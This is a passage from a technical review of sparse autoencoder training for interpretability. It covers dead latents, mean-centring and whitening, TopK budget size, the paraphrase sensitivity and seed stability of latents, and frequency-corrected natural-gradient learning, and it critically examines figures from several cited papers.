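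The offset learns slowly for two reasons. First, encoder weights multiply the input, so a small change to them has a large effect when the input is large, while a change to the offset has the same effect whatever the input. The winners therefore learn to represent the mean long before the offset does. Second, once they have, little of the mean is left in the reconstruction error for the offset to correct. When Simon and colleagues froze all the other weights at $\gamma = 20$, the offset covered 99% of the mean within about 120,000 steps, compared with only 87% after a million steps of normal training.

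Recovery thus depends on the absolute size of the mean as well as on $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and in both about 98% of latents are dead at the start, as the formula predicts. But the mean is about 80,000 long in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, the AlphaFold3 SAE still had 98% dead latents, while the ESM3 SAE had 83%. (The lower figure of 72% for AlphaFold3 probably reflects different training settings.)

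The revival also kills some latents. As the winners' activations fall, these latents drop below zero and become dead-by-ReLU. At $\gamma = 20$, about one latent died this way for every two that revived, and at $\gamma = 30$ the numbers were roughly equal. In one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, most of the dictionary changed from one kind of death to the other. The share of dead-by-TopK latents fell by 79 percentage points while the share of dead-by-ReLU latents rose by 76, so the total hardly changed.

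AuxK, the auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on the reconstruction error, prevents many of these new deaths. It gives a gradient to dead latents whose scores are sometimes positive, which helps them stay above zero while the winners' activations fall. But it also sets negative scores to zero, so it can't train latents whose scores are always negative, and it doesn't noticeably speed up the offset. AuxK kept new deaths close to zero up to a $\gamma$ of about 20. At 30 it no longer did, though most of the dead-by-ReLU latents at that value had been dead from the start.

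### Starting the offset at the mean

The simplest fix, called mean-centring, is to set $b$ to the average activation before training. This makes the shift zero for every latent, so none starts dead because of the mean. Mean-centring reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. In layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training with no countermeasure, 25% with AuxK and close to zero with mean-centring.

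Centring also helped with interpretation. Using SAEs with a budget of 16, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins, had at least one latent that predicted them well (an F1 score above 0.7, which requires few false alarms and few misses).

| Latents | Concepts found, uncentred | Concepts found, centred |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
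| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred SAE found more concepts than an uncentred one with four times as many latents. This is the most direct evidence so far that an SAE is less useful for interpretation when a few latents monopolise selection. But the result covers only one layer of one model, and part of the gain may come from having more live latents. Another test on ESM3 scored how similar each latent's strongest inputs were. About 1,400 latents were alive without centring, while about 5,000 had scores above zero with it.

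On artificial data, Simon and colleagues could compare the learned directions with the true features. The average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without. An SAE can still reconstruct a large constant vector well when eight out of ten latents are dead or mixed up with the mean, so reconstruction error alone might not reveal the problem.

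The choice of average matters for some models. Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the activation vectors, because a few extreme tokens can pull the ordinary mean far from a typical vector. In one layer of the image model DINOv3-B, 58% of latents were dead at the start without centring, 92% with centring on the ordinary mean, and none with centring on the geometric median.

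Gao and colleagues had already set the offset to the geometric median in 2024, so anyone who follows their full recipe avoids this problem. The mean therefore probably doesn't explain why up to 90% of their latents died without countermeasures.

### When almost all the variation lies in a few directions

For Evo1, a model of DNA, centring reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start of training only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% remained dead after training. All of these latents had positive scores on some inputs, but their scores were never among the 64 largest.

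This happens because just 4 of Evo1's 4,096 principal components (perpendicular directions of variation, ordered by size) account for 99% of the variance. A latent's score varies widely only if its encoder direction lines up with one of these four. Suppose two latents both respond mainly to the first component, but one responds two thirds as strongly as the other. Their scores rise and fall together, so the weaker latent never overtakes the stronger one. With thousands of latents following the same few signals, a small group wins on every input. Unlike the winners that a large mean produces, these latents do respond to the input, but only to a few of the directions in which it varies.

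PCA whitening removes this imbalance by rescaling the activations so that every principal component has the same variance. It brought the share of latents dead at the start to zero in Evo1, and in the early layers of four other models where centring had left between 21% and 26% dead. Partial whitening also worked. If the variance of component $j$ is $\lambda_j$, Simon and colleagues changed it to

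$$\lambda_j^{\,1-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha = 0$ leaves the data unchanged and $\alpha = 1$ is full whitening. The dead latents disappeared at an $\alpha$ of about 0.6. Rescaling each original dimension separately still left 49% dead, because it doesn't remove the correlations between dimensions.

A drawback of whitening is that it gives directions that carried almost none of the variance, and may be mostly noise, the same variance as the rest. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) measured the effects of whitening for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Averaged over their settings, sparse probing accuracy with one latent rose from 0.754 to 0.809, while the share of variance explained fell from 0.837 to 0.794. Two tests of whether removing a concept's latents affects only that concept showed no significant change.

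Sarawatula and Klindt undid the whitening before they calculated the reconstruction error, so the loss was still the error on the original activations. But they selected latents by their whitened scores, and the latents with the largest scores aren't necessarily the ones that reduce this error the most. This is another selection rule that improves probing results at the expense of some reconstruction accuracy.

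Simon and colleagues suggest checking the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the variation is spread over. In their data, centring was enough when the effective rank was above about 2% of the number of dimensions, and whitening was necessary below that.

### Attention outputs in language models

This problem mostly doesn't affect language models, at least in the residual stream, the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer. Simon and colleagues were able to train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model for which they ran full training. In some layers, though, many latents are dead before training, including 33% in one layer of GPT-2 and 67% in one layer of the text model ModernBERT. Centring reduced both figures to zero.

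Dead latents are harder to avoid in SAEs trained on attention outputs, which the attention layers add to the residual stream. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that the effective rank of these outputs is about 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. Among SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, those trained on activations with a lower effective rank had more dead latents. In one TopK SAE trained on attention outputs, 87% of the roughly one million latents were dead.

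Wang and colleagues reduced this to below 1% by initializing the latents in the directions where the activations vary most and using a version of the training algorithm that does not update inactive latents. They also found that latents revived by AuxK contributed little to reconstruction, so having fewer dead latents does not always mean an SAE is better. It is still unclear whether the low rank directly causes latents to die. An effective rank of 60% is far above Evo1's, which is below 0.1%, and initializing latents in the main directions did not work well on Evo1. Simon and colleagues had to confine the whole dictionary to one or two directions to get few dead latents there.

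### Extreme activations on a few tokens

Language models do have the rare, extreme activations that the lottery claim describes. On a few tokens, often the first one in a text, some dimensions take enormous values known as massive activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that because of these tokens, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they tested lies along a single direction. Centring doesn't remove this variance, because the values are large on only a few tokens.

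On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 latents selected by TopK SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B had a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with this direction. A single latent pointing straight along the direction could have replaced them. TopK doesn't favor that solution, because several latents whose other components cancel out give the same error without exceeding the limit of 64.

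Delisle and Tan removed the direction from the SAE's input and added it back to the reconstruction. The error in all other directions fell by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model. In GPT-2, about 84% of this improvement was on ordinary tokens. Under TopK, ordinary tokens can't gain active latents from the extreme ones, so their improvement probably came from latents that had learned better directions.

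This is the closest match so far to rare, strong activations crowding out others, but it happens within single tokens. BatchTopK could worsen the problem by letting an extreme token take places from the rest of the batch. It could also reduce the problem, because a token no longer has to use 64 latents if one is enough. Bussmann and colleagues found that the token at the beginning of a text often used very few latents, which points to the second possibility.

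The concentration of variance also affects how to read the results for Sampled-SAE. Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction holds 93.4% of the variance in the middle layer of Pythia-160M, the model that Oozeer and colleagues used. SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of the error lies outside it:

$$\text{FVU outside the direction} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}}{1 - 0.934}$$

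Oozeer and colleagues used different text, but if the same share applies to their data, BatchTopK's FVU of 0.025 corresponds to about 0.38 outside the dominant direction, and the FVU of 0.047 for Sampled-SAE with the L2 norm corresponds to about 0.71. BatchTopK would then miss more than a third of the variation that most latents are meant to explain, and Sampled-SAE would miss more than two thirds.

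## Budget size and the reliability of rare latents

Raising the budget $k$ eases the competition between latents for places, but two papers seem to conflict on how it affects the latents themselves. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that rarely firing latents became less reliable as the budget grew. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) found that too small a budget makes latents mix features that tend to occur together, and that most published SAEs have budgets below the best value.

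### Whether a latent survives a paraphrase

Ideally, a latent labeled "harmful requests" would fire on every harmful request, however it is worded. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied the probability that a latent fires on texts similar to those that activate it, which they call feature sensitivity. Low sensitivity is easy to miss because researchers usually label a latent by looking only at texts where it fires.

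Huang and colleagues measure sensitivity with paraphrases. If $A_i(x) = 1$ when latent $i$ is active on text $x$, its sensitivity is

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x\,:\,A_i(x)=1}\; P\bigl[A_i(x') = 1\bigr]$$

where $x'$ is a random paraphrase of $x$. A latent that is active on ten texts and stays active on seven of their paraphrases has a sensitivity of 0.7. The language model GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Huang and colleagues checked by hand that they kept the meaning.

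Their main experiments used TopK SAEs trained on 10 million tokens of activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They sorted latents by firing frequency into rare (0.5% to 5% of tokens), medium (5% to 50%) and common (50% or more). With 12,288 latents and $k = 128$, the average firing frequency is at most 1.04%, so many of the latents they call rare fire more often than average. They excluded latents that fire on less than 0.5% of tokens from all averages, because these gave too few examples. At this width and budget, that excludes about 8,758 of the 11,892 live latents, or 74%.

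### Nine combinations of width and budget

Researchers who scale up an SAE often increase its width and its budget together. When Huang and colleagues went from 3,072 latents with $k = 32$ to 12,288 latents with $k = 128$, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common latents stayed above 0.95.

To separate the two causes, they trained SAEs with every combination of three widths (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288) and three budgets (32, 64 and 128), using three random seeds for each. The table shows the averages over the three widths.

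| Budget $k$ | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with a crowded cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Dictionary width had little effect on sensitivity, which averaged 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 across the three budgets, from the narrowest dictionary to the widest. Reconstruction improved with the budget, as expected. At the largest width, the squared error fell from 1.35 at $k = 32$ to 0.89 at $k = 128$.

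Huang and colleagues do not give the nine separate results, so the fall is hard to check at any one width. For 12,288 latents and $k = 128$, they report a rare-latent sensitivity of 0.585 in most places but 0.454 in one table. Differences between seeds could explain only a small part of this gap. The average over all three budgets at this width is 0.570. If 0.585 is right, the two smaller budgets average about 0.563, and sensitivity did not fall with $k$ at this width. If 0.454 is right, they average 0.628, and sensitivity did fall.

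The average can also fall without any latent becoming less dependable. Suppose a latent fires on ten texts when $k = 32$, and still fires when seven of them are paraphrased. A larger budget lowers the cut-off, so the latent might also fire on ten more texts where its score is weaker. If it now fires on paraphrases of eight of the first ten texts and four of the others, its sensitivity falls from 0.7 to 0.6, even though it fires on twelve paraphrases instead of seven. Raising $k$ also changes which latents count as rare. A latent that fires 0.4% of the time is left out of the average, but it joins the rare group if a larger budget raises its rate to 1%.

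### Distance from the cut-off

Huang and colleagues explain the fall by crowding at the cut-off. They measure this with the gap between the last score that TopK keeps and the first one it rejects:

$$m = p_{(k)} - p_{(k+1)}$$

Here $p_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest score on a text. A text counts as near the cut-off if $m$ is below 0.01, and the last column of the table above uses this threshold. If the gap is that small, a slight change in wording can reverse the order of the two latents.

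Some of the rise with $k$ is what we would expect from any list of numbers, because scores lie closer together further down the ranking. For $n$ scores drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the expected gap is about

$$\frac{s}{n\,\phi(t_k)}$$

where $t_k$ is the cut-off in standard deviations and $\phi(t_k)$ is the height of the standard bell curve there. With 12,288 latents, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 shrinks this gap by a factor of 3.4. Raising the width from 3,072 to 12,288 at $k = 128$ shrinks it by a factor of only 1.2. This may be why crowding followed the budget and hardly changed with width.

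Huang and colleagues also measured how far each selected latent's score was above the cut-off (its active margin). They divided the selected latents into eight equal groups by margin and recorded how many in each group were no longer selected on the paraphrase.

| Margin above the cut-off | Average rank on the source | Average rank on the paraphrase | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.16 | 120 | 156 | 94.1% |
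| 0.16 to 0.34 | 104 | 133 | 89.6% |
| 0.34 to 0.56 | 88 | 120 | 83.0% |
| 0.56 to 0.88 | 72 | 99 | 67.7% |
| 0.88 to 1.3 | 56 | 80 | 44.7% |
| 1.3 to 2.1 | 41 | 57 | 20.3% |
| 2.1 to 4.5 | 26 | 38 | 8.0% |
| 4.5 to 62 | 10 | 13 | 0.6% |

For example, one latent ranked 128th, the last place in the budget, with a margin of 0.022 on a sentence saying that the band BIGBANG "transcends language". On a paraphrase saying that the group "surpasses language barriers", the latent fell to 155th, outside the budget.

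Huang and colleagues use the AUROC to measure how well margins predict dropping out. It is the probability that a randomly chosen latent that dropped out had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen one that stayed. Chance would give 0.5 and perfect prediction would give 1. The AUROC was 0.728 at layer 8 of GPT-2 and between 0.747 and 0.850 at six other layers.

### Outranked by rivals, or just weak

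A latent can drop out in two ways. Latents with higher scores can push it out of the top $k$, which is crowding, or it can stay in the top $k$ with a score that is no longer positive, in which case the SAE sets it to zero. Huang and colleagues say they report the two separately, but they give no figures for the split.

Their table of margins suggests that the second cause is common. In the fourth group, 67.7% of latents dropped out, but the average rank on the paraphrase was 99, well inside the top 128. If all of those latents had been outranked, each would have ranked 129th or lower. The average rank $r$ of the rest would then have to satisfy

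$$0.677 \times 129 + 0.323\,r \le 99.2, \qquad r \le 37$$

They had started at about 72nd, so rewording the text would have had to move them up 35 places on average. More likely, many of the latents that dropped out were still in the top 128 but had scores of zero or below.

Some of these latents may not have been active on the source text either. The table covers 37,756 cases from 295 pairs of texts, or about 128 per pair, so it seems to include every selected latent, whether or not its score was positive. Huang and colleagues note that the 128th score is often negative and that this affects their list of examples, which includes the BIGBANG latent. A narrow gap between two negative scores does not affect which latents are active.

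We can't use the AUROC to tell whether latents drop out because their scores are low or because other latents compete with them. On any one text the cut-off is the same for every latent, so the latents with the smallest margins are also those with the lowest scores. We would expect weak latents to drop out more often even without this competition.

Huang and colleagues repeated the measurement on a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, where latents aren't ranked against one another. The drop-out rate still fell from 61.8% for the latents closest to their thresholds to 1.5% for those furthest away. They take this as a sign that their account extends beyond TopK. It also means that crowding isn't needed to explain the pattern.

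Longer training reduced crowding but made rare latents less reliable, which is hard to reconcile with crowding as the main cause. In SAEs with 12,288 latents and $k = 128$, the share of texts near the cut-off fell from 66.5% after 200,000 tokens to 54.0% after 10 million, while the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.793 to 0.585.

### Averaging over tokens

An SAE normally processes one token at a time. To compare a text with its paraphrase, Huang and colleagues averaged the activation vectors of up to 64 tokens and ran the SAE on the average. The encoder only multiplies and adds, so a latent's score on the average vector is the average of its scores on the tokens:

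$$p_i\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t\right) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_i(x_t)$$

Averaging scores across tokens puts latents that fire on only a few tokens at a disadvantage. In a 30-token text, a latent that scores 9 on one token and –0.5 on the other 29 averages –0.18, so it is inactive on the text as a whole, while one that scores 2 on every token averages 2. Averaging therefore favours the steady, moderate latents that Oozeer and colleagues expected to lose under BatchTopK.

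The counts fit this explanation. At $k = 128$ there were 2,599 rare latents, each active on at least 0.5% of tokens, so an average token activates at least 13 of them. In the evaluation, rare latents were active on source texts 918 times, across 148 pairs drawn from about 75 texts. That is about 12 per text if each text is counted once, or 6 if it is counted once per pair. Huang and colleagues also give 131 as the average number of rare latents active on a source text, which is impossible with a budget of 128. It is probably the number of different rare latents active anywhere in the evaluation. If so, the measured sensitivity comes from about 5% of the rare group.

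The 128th score is often negative, whereas Gao and colleagues found that the $k$ largest scores on single tokens are almost always positive. Averaging probably explains this difference too.

### Training latents to keep their rank

Huang and colleagues used their diagnosis to design an extra training loss called pairwise rank stabilization. The loss applies to pairs of averaged activation vectors, one from a source text $x$ and one from its paraphrase $x'$, while the SAE still learns reconstruction from single tokens.

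For each pair, the method first lists the latents that are active on the source, $S(x)$. It then finds the strongest losers on the paraphrase, which are the $R$ latents ranked just below the cut-off, from $k+1$ to $k+R$. It combines their scores into a single level to beat:

$$B(x') = \log\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=k+1}^{k+R} e^{\,p_{(j)}(x')}\right)$$

This is a kind of average that gives more weight to the higher scores. The last step penalizes every latent from the source list whose score on the paraphrase is not at least 0.01 above this level:

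$$L_{\text{rank}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{i \in S(x)}\bigl[\max\bigl(0,\; 0.01 - p_i(x') + B(x')\bigr)\bigr]$$

Training then raises the scores of latents just above the cut-off and lowers the scores of those just below it. Huang and colleagues tried sixteen combinations of $R$ and $\lambda$, and all of them raised the sensitivity of rare latents, by 4.9 to 12.3 percentage points. The best settings were $R = 8$ and $\lambda = 0.004$.

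They compared the method with several alternatives on 148 pairs of texts, using SAEs with 12,288 latents and $k = 128$.

| Training | Sensitivity of rare latents | Squared error | Live latents | Texts near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.585 | 0.880 | 96.7% | 54.0% |
| Wider gap on every text | 0.428 | 3.584 | 73.2% | 26.8% |
| Similar activations for paraphrases | 0.505 | 0.881 | 96.8% | 54.0% |
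| Same active latents for paraphrases | 0.655 | 0.886 | 96.6% | 53.7% |
| Rank stabilization | 0.707 | 0.888 | 96.7% | 54.4% |

Training with a loss that widens the gap between the last winner and the first loser on every text halved the number of crowded texts, but it made rare latents less reliable and quadrupled the error. Any wide gap satisfies this loss, whichever latents are above it, so a text and its paraphrase can have different clear winners. The loss also pulls scores away from the values that give the best reconstruction, and about a quarter of the dictionary died. Rank stabilization raised sensitivity while leaving the number of crowded texts almost unchanged. An uncrowded cut-off is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for latents to be reliable.

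Huang and colleagues had chosen rank stabilization and its settings on these 148 pairs, so they tested it again on 1,712 new ones. Sensitivity rose 8.8 points, from 0.467 to 0.555. They did not test the runner-up on the new pairs. That method trains the SAE to activate the same latents on both texts in a pair, and it had gained 7.1 points in the first comparison. Rank stabilization had much smaller effects in other models. Sensitivity rose 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it was already 0.929, and fell 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B.

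The new loss compares a latent only with competing latents, not with zero, so it directly corrects only drop-outs caused by being outranked. The gain on GPT-2 is therefore some evidence that crowding matters. But raising a latent's scores in general would also keep it active on more paraphrases. Huang and colleagues also measured how often a rare latent that was active on a source text was active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text, and the result suggests that such a general increase accounts for much of the gain.

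| Training | Active on the true paraphrase | Active on an unrelated paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.690 | 0.452 | 0.238 |
| Rank stabilization | 0.755 | 0.507 | 0.248 |

Activity rose by 6.5 points on the true paraphrase and by 5.5 on unrelated text, so the ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. The figure of 45% is also surprisingly high for latents that fire on at most 5% of tokens, which suggests that most of the cases come from a few latents that are active on many of the averaged texts, regardless of topic.

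### Strong examples and repeated training runs

Tian and colleagues found that the budget had the opposite effect. They showed a language model 15 short passages on which a latent fired, asked it for ten similar ones, and measured the latent's sensitivity as the fraction of new passages that activated it. In JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with about 20 to 200 active latents per token, sensitivity rose slightly with the number of active latents. A noisier comparison of seven SAE designs, including TopK and BatchTopK, showed the same general trend. Width had a larger effect than the budget, with average sensitivity at 0.92 to 0.94 for 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for a million.

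The choice of examples could explain the disagreement. Ten of Tian and colleagues' 15 passages were those that activated the latent most strongly, and the other five came from a sample that favoured strong activations. Huang and colleagues counted every activation, however weak. A larger budget lowers the cut-off, which should make it easier for a latent to fire on texts that resemble its strongest examples and so would raise Tian and colleagues' measure. It also adds weak activations that a paraphrase can easily remove, which would lower Huang and colleagues' measure.

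Tian and colleagues also included much rarer latents than Huang and colleagues, whose limit was 0.5% of tokens. Tian and colleagues required 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, which a latent can reach by firing on 0.00075% of tokens. In an SAE with a million latents, sensitivity had almost no correlation with firing frequency (–0.06), so rare latents are not always less reliable than common ones. However, they also left out latents that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. This filter and the 15-passage minimum together removed 79% of latents at the largest width.

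Another kind of reliability is whether a latent reappears when a researcher retrains the SAE with a different random seed. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should measure this routinely. They report an average correlation of 0.80 between matched latents in TopK SAEs. Latents seem to reappear less reliably with larger budgets. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. They call a latent unstable if at most 5% of the other SAEs contain a similar decoder direction (a cosine of at least 0.7), and stable if at least 95% do. They then repeated the measurement with other budgets and designs.

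| Design | Active latents | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs gave almost identical results, so pooling the budget over a batch had little effect. We might have expected a difference if rare, extreme activations were distorting what BatchTopK SAEs learn. In JumpReLU SAEs, which have no fixed budget, the share of unstable latents did not grow with the number of active latents. Unstable latents in the TopK SAEs fired less often than stable ones (on 0.18% vs. 0.44% of tokens), and removing them barely harmed reconstruction. As a group, they covered nearly the same subspace in every run, so the SAEs probably divided the same information in different ways.

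Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried larger budgets on Pythia-70m, a very small language model. With 8,192 latents, they found that 64.2% were stable over three seeds at $k = 64$, 55.7% at $k = 128$ and only 3.4% at $k = 256$. Most of the dictionary was also nearly unused at the largest budget. The share of latents that fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens fell from 97.3% at $k = 64$ to 21.4% at $k = 256$. Because the firing frequencies add up to $k$, if nearly all the selected scores are positive, the average frequency of the latents in use was about

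$$\frac{64}{0.973 \times 8{,}192} \approx 0.8\%, \qquad \frac{256}{0.214 \times 8{,}192} \approx 14.6\%$$

In this case, quadrupling the budget did not help rare latents. The additional places went to a small group of dense latents. The budget was extreme for this model, though, because its activation vectors have only 512 dimensions.

Lim and colleagues also expected latents with many close neighbours in decoder direction to be less stable, but found that they were more stable. A latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency. Having similar neighbours is therefore different from competing with other latents for a place in the budget.

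### When the budget is too small

*Sparse but Wrong* shows that a small budget can make latents mix features, a problem that paraphrase tests cannot detect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data from five features, with an average of two present on each input. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an average budget of 2 learned all five correctly. When they started an SAE at this correct solution and trained it with a budget of 1.8, the latents for the other four features all took on part of the first feature's direction.

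If the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the four latents took on a negative component of its direction. This could affect nearly every latent in a language model's SAE, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

A larger test used 50 correlated features, with an average of 11 present at a time. An SAE with a budget of 11 recovered the features. With a budget of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct. With a budget of 5, every latent was affected, especially those for frequent features. As the paper's theorem predicts, mixing lowers the reconstruction error. With five active latents, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE containing the true features had an error of 4.88, so choosing the SAE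 with the lower error would mean rejecting the correct one.

An SAE that starts training with too small a budget does not fully recover when the budget is raised later. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE with a budget of 2 and another with a budget of 20, and gradually moved both to the correct value of 11. The SAE that started at 20 learned the right features, while the one that started at 2 kept many wrong ones. This is another reason to start with a large budget and reduce it, as Makhzani and Frey did.

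In language models, the true number of active features is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore look at how similar the decoder directions are to one another, on the assumption that latents that mix the same features will point in similar directions. For $n$ latents, their measure is the average absolute cosine over all pairs:

$$c = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

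In the test with 50 features, $c$ was lowest at the correct budget. In BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, $c$ rose sharply for both models once the budget fell below about 200 active latents per token. Sparse probing performance on more than 100 tasks was also best near 200. Most of the public SAEs surveyed had fewer than 100 active latents per token.

This evidence is less direct than the artificial tests. On one layer of Gemma, $c$ was almost flat over a wide range of budgets, so it could rule out very small budgets but not identify the best one. Sparse probing is also a limited test of whether the directions are right, because Korznikov and colleagues' SAE with frozen random directions did as well in one-latent probing as a fully trained SAE.

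### How both results can hold

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure whether a latent's direction matches a single feature, while Huang and colleagues measure whether the latent fires consistently. A larger budget could improve the directions and still add many weak activations that disappear when the text is paraphrased.

Mixing could even make a latent look more reliable. Suppose a paraphrase removes any given feature from the activation 40% of the time. A latent that detects one feature then has a sensitivity of 0.6. A latent that fires when either of two features is present drops out only if the paraphrase removes both. If the two losses are independent, a text that contains both features gives a sensitivity of

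$$1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$$

The mixed latent stays active on more paraphrases, although it is harder to interpret. Some of the higher sensitivity at $k = 32$ may therefore come from mixtures. Agreement between seeds has a similar weakness, because SAEs trained on the same data face the same correlations and could learn the same mixtures. Huang and colleagues could not check for this in GPT-2, where the true features are unknown. A researcher could check using artificial data with known features, by adding small random changes to each input in place of paraphrases and measuring sensitivity at budgets below, at and above the correct one.

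The ranges of $k$ also differ. Huang and colleagues' largest budget, 128, is below the roughly 200 that worked best on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. GPT-2 small has much shorter activation vectors, so its best budget may be lower, but they did not determine it. A researcher who chose $k = 32$ because rare latents had the highest sensitivity in their experiment might be choosing the budget with the most mixing.

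One budget may not suit every latent, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspected from their BatchTopK SAE with 750 active latents per token. In their artificial data, a small budget harmed latents for frequent features the most. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a large budget reduced the sensitivity of rare latents much more than that of common ones.

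## Rare features are also learned more slowly

A rare feature can be missing from an SAE even if the selection rule never excludes its latent. A latent learns only from the tokens on which it fires, and a feature that appears on one token in 100,000 supplies just 500 such tokens in a training run of 50 million. This problem would affect any SAE, whatever its selection rule.

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found signs of this in a public SAE for GPT-2 small that has no top-k rule. The SAE's error on single tokens was lower for tokens that are more common in ordinary text. In their account, the most common tokens get their own latents, while less common tokens share a latent with others of similar meaning.

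As a remedy, Dooms and Wilhelm added a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, which supplies a baseline reconstruction without using any latents. SAEs with the table reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active latents. Each vector changes only when its token appears, so they had to give the table a higher learning rate than the rest of the SAE.

### Why the gradient shrinks with frequency

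A paper from October 2026, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, gives a mathematical account of this effect and proposes a method called BeFOND to counter it. The simplest case has one feature with true direction $\phi^*$, which is present with strength 1 on a share $\rho$ of inputs. Its latent has decoder direction $\phi$ and fires exactly when the feature is present. Each input with the feature contributes $\phi - \phi^*$ to the gradient and every other input contributes nothing, so the average is

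$$\text{gradient} = \rho\,(\phi - \phi^*)$$

With learning rate $\eta$, the share of the original error remaining after $t$ steps is about $e^{-\eta\rho t}$. If $\eta$ is 0.1, a feature present on 40% of inputs needs about 58 steps to lose 90% of its error, while one present on 0.05% needs about 46,000.

The latents in BeFOND are either on or off, but the same reasoning extends to ordinary SAEs. If the feature has strength $m$, and its latent wins selection on a share $s$ of the inputs that contain it, the error shrinks at the rate

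$$\eta\,\rho\,s\,m^2$$

A feature's strength affects learning speed twice, because it scales both the reconstruction error and the latent's activation. A latent also doesn't learn from inputs where it isn't selected, so if its feature appears on 0.05% of inputs and it is selected on only half of them, it learns as slowly as a latent that is always selected for a feature on 0.025% of inputs.

The formula also means that slow learning can look like the activation lottery. In Oozeer and colleagues' artificial data, $\rho m^2$ is 0.02 for a rare, strong feature and 0.008 for a frequent, weak one. The autoencoder would learn the rare feature 2.5 times as fast as the frequent one even if the two never competed for a place.

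### What Fisher preconditioning divides out

BeFOND corrects for frequency with the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change to a parameter alters a model's predictions. Changing the decoder direction of a feature affects only the inputs that contain it, so the Fisher information for that direction is also proportional to $\rho$. Preconditioning divides the gradient by this quantity:

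$$\frac{\rho\,(\phi - \phi^*)}{\rho} = \phi - \phi^*$$

Both features in the example would then need about 23 steps. Mathematicians call a gradient corrected in this way a natural gradient.

With many features, $\rho$ is replaced by a matrix of how often each pair of latents is active together, with the individual frequencies on its diagonal. Its condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, is how many times longer the slowest direction takes to learn than the fastest. The condition number is at least the highest frequency divided by the lowest.

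Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, and feature frequencies may too. If the $r$-th most common of $K$ features has a frequency proportional to $1/r^\alpha$, the condition number is at least $K^\alpha$.

Most SAE researchers train with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by the square root of its average squared value. For a rare feature, the average squared gradient is proportional to $\rho$, so Adam divides by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{\rho}$, and the average update is still proportional to $\sqrt{\rho}$. This lowers the bound on the condition number to $K^{\alpha/2}$. The table gives the lowest possible condition number for 16,384 features.

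| Feature frequencies | Plain gradient descent | Adam | Fisher preconditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipf, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 128 | 11 | 1 |
| From 40% down to 0.05% | 800 | 28 | 1 |
| Zipf, $\alpha = 1$ | 16,384 | 128 | 1 |

These results hold under restrictive conditions. The theorem assumes that the pattern of active latents is fixed and that latents fire together at exactly the rates given by the model's prior. The bound for Adam also assumes that the decoder is already close to its best value. In practice, BeFOND meets these conditions only approximately.

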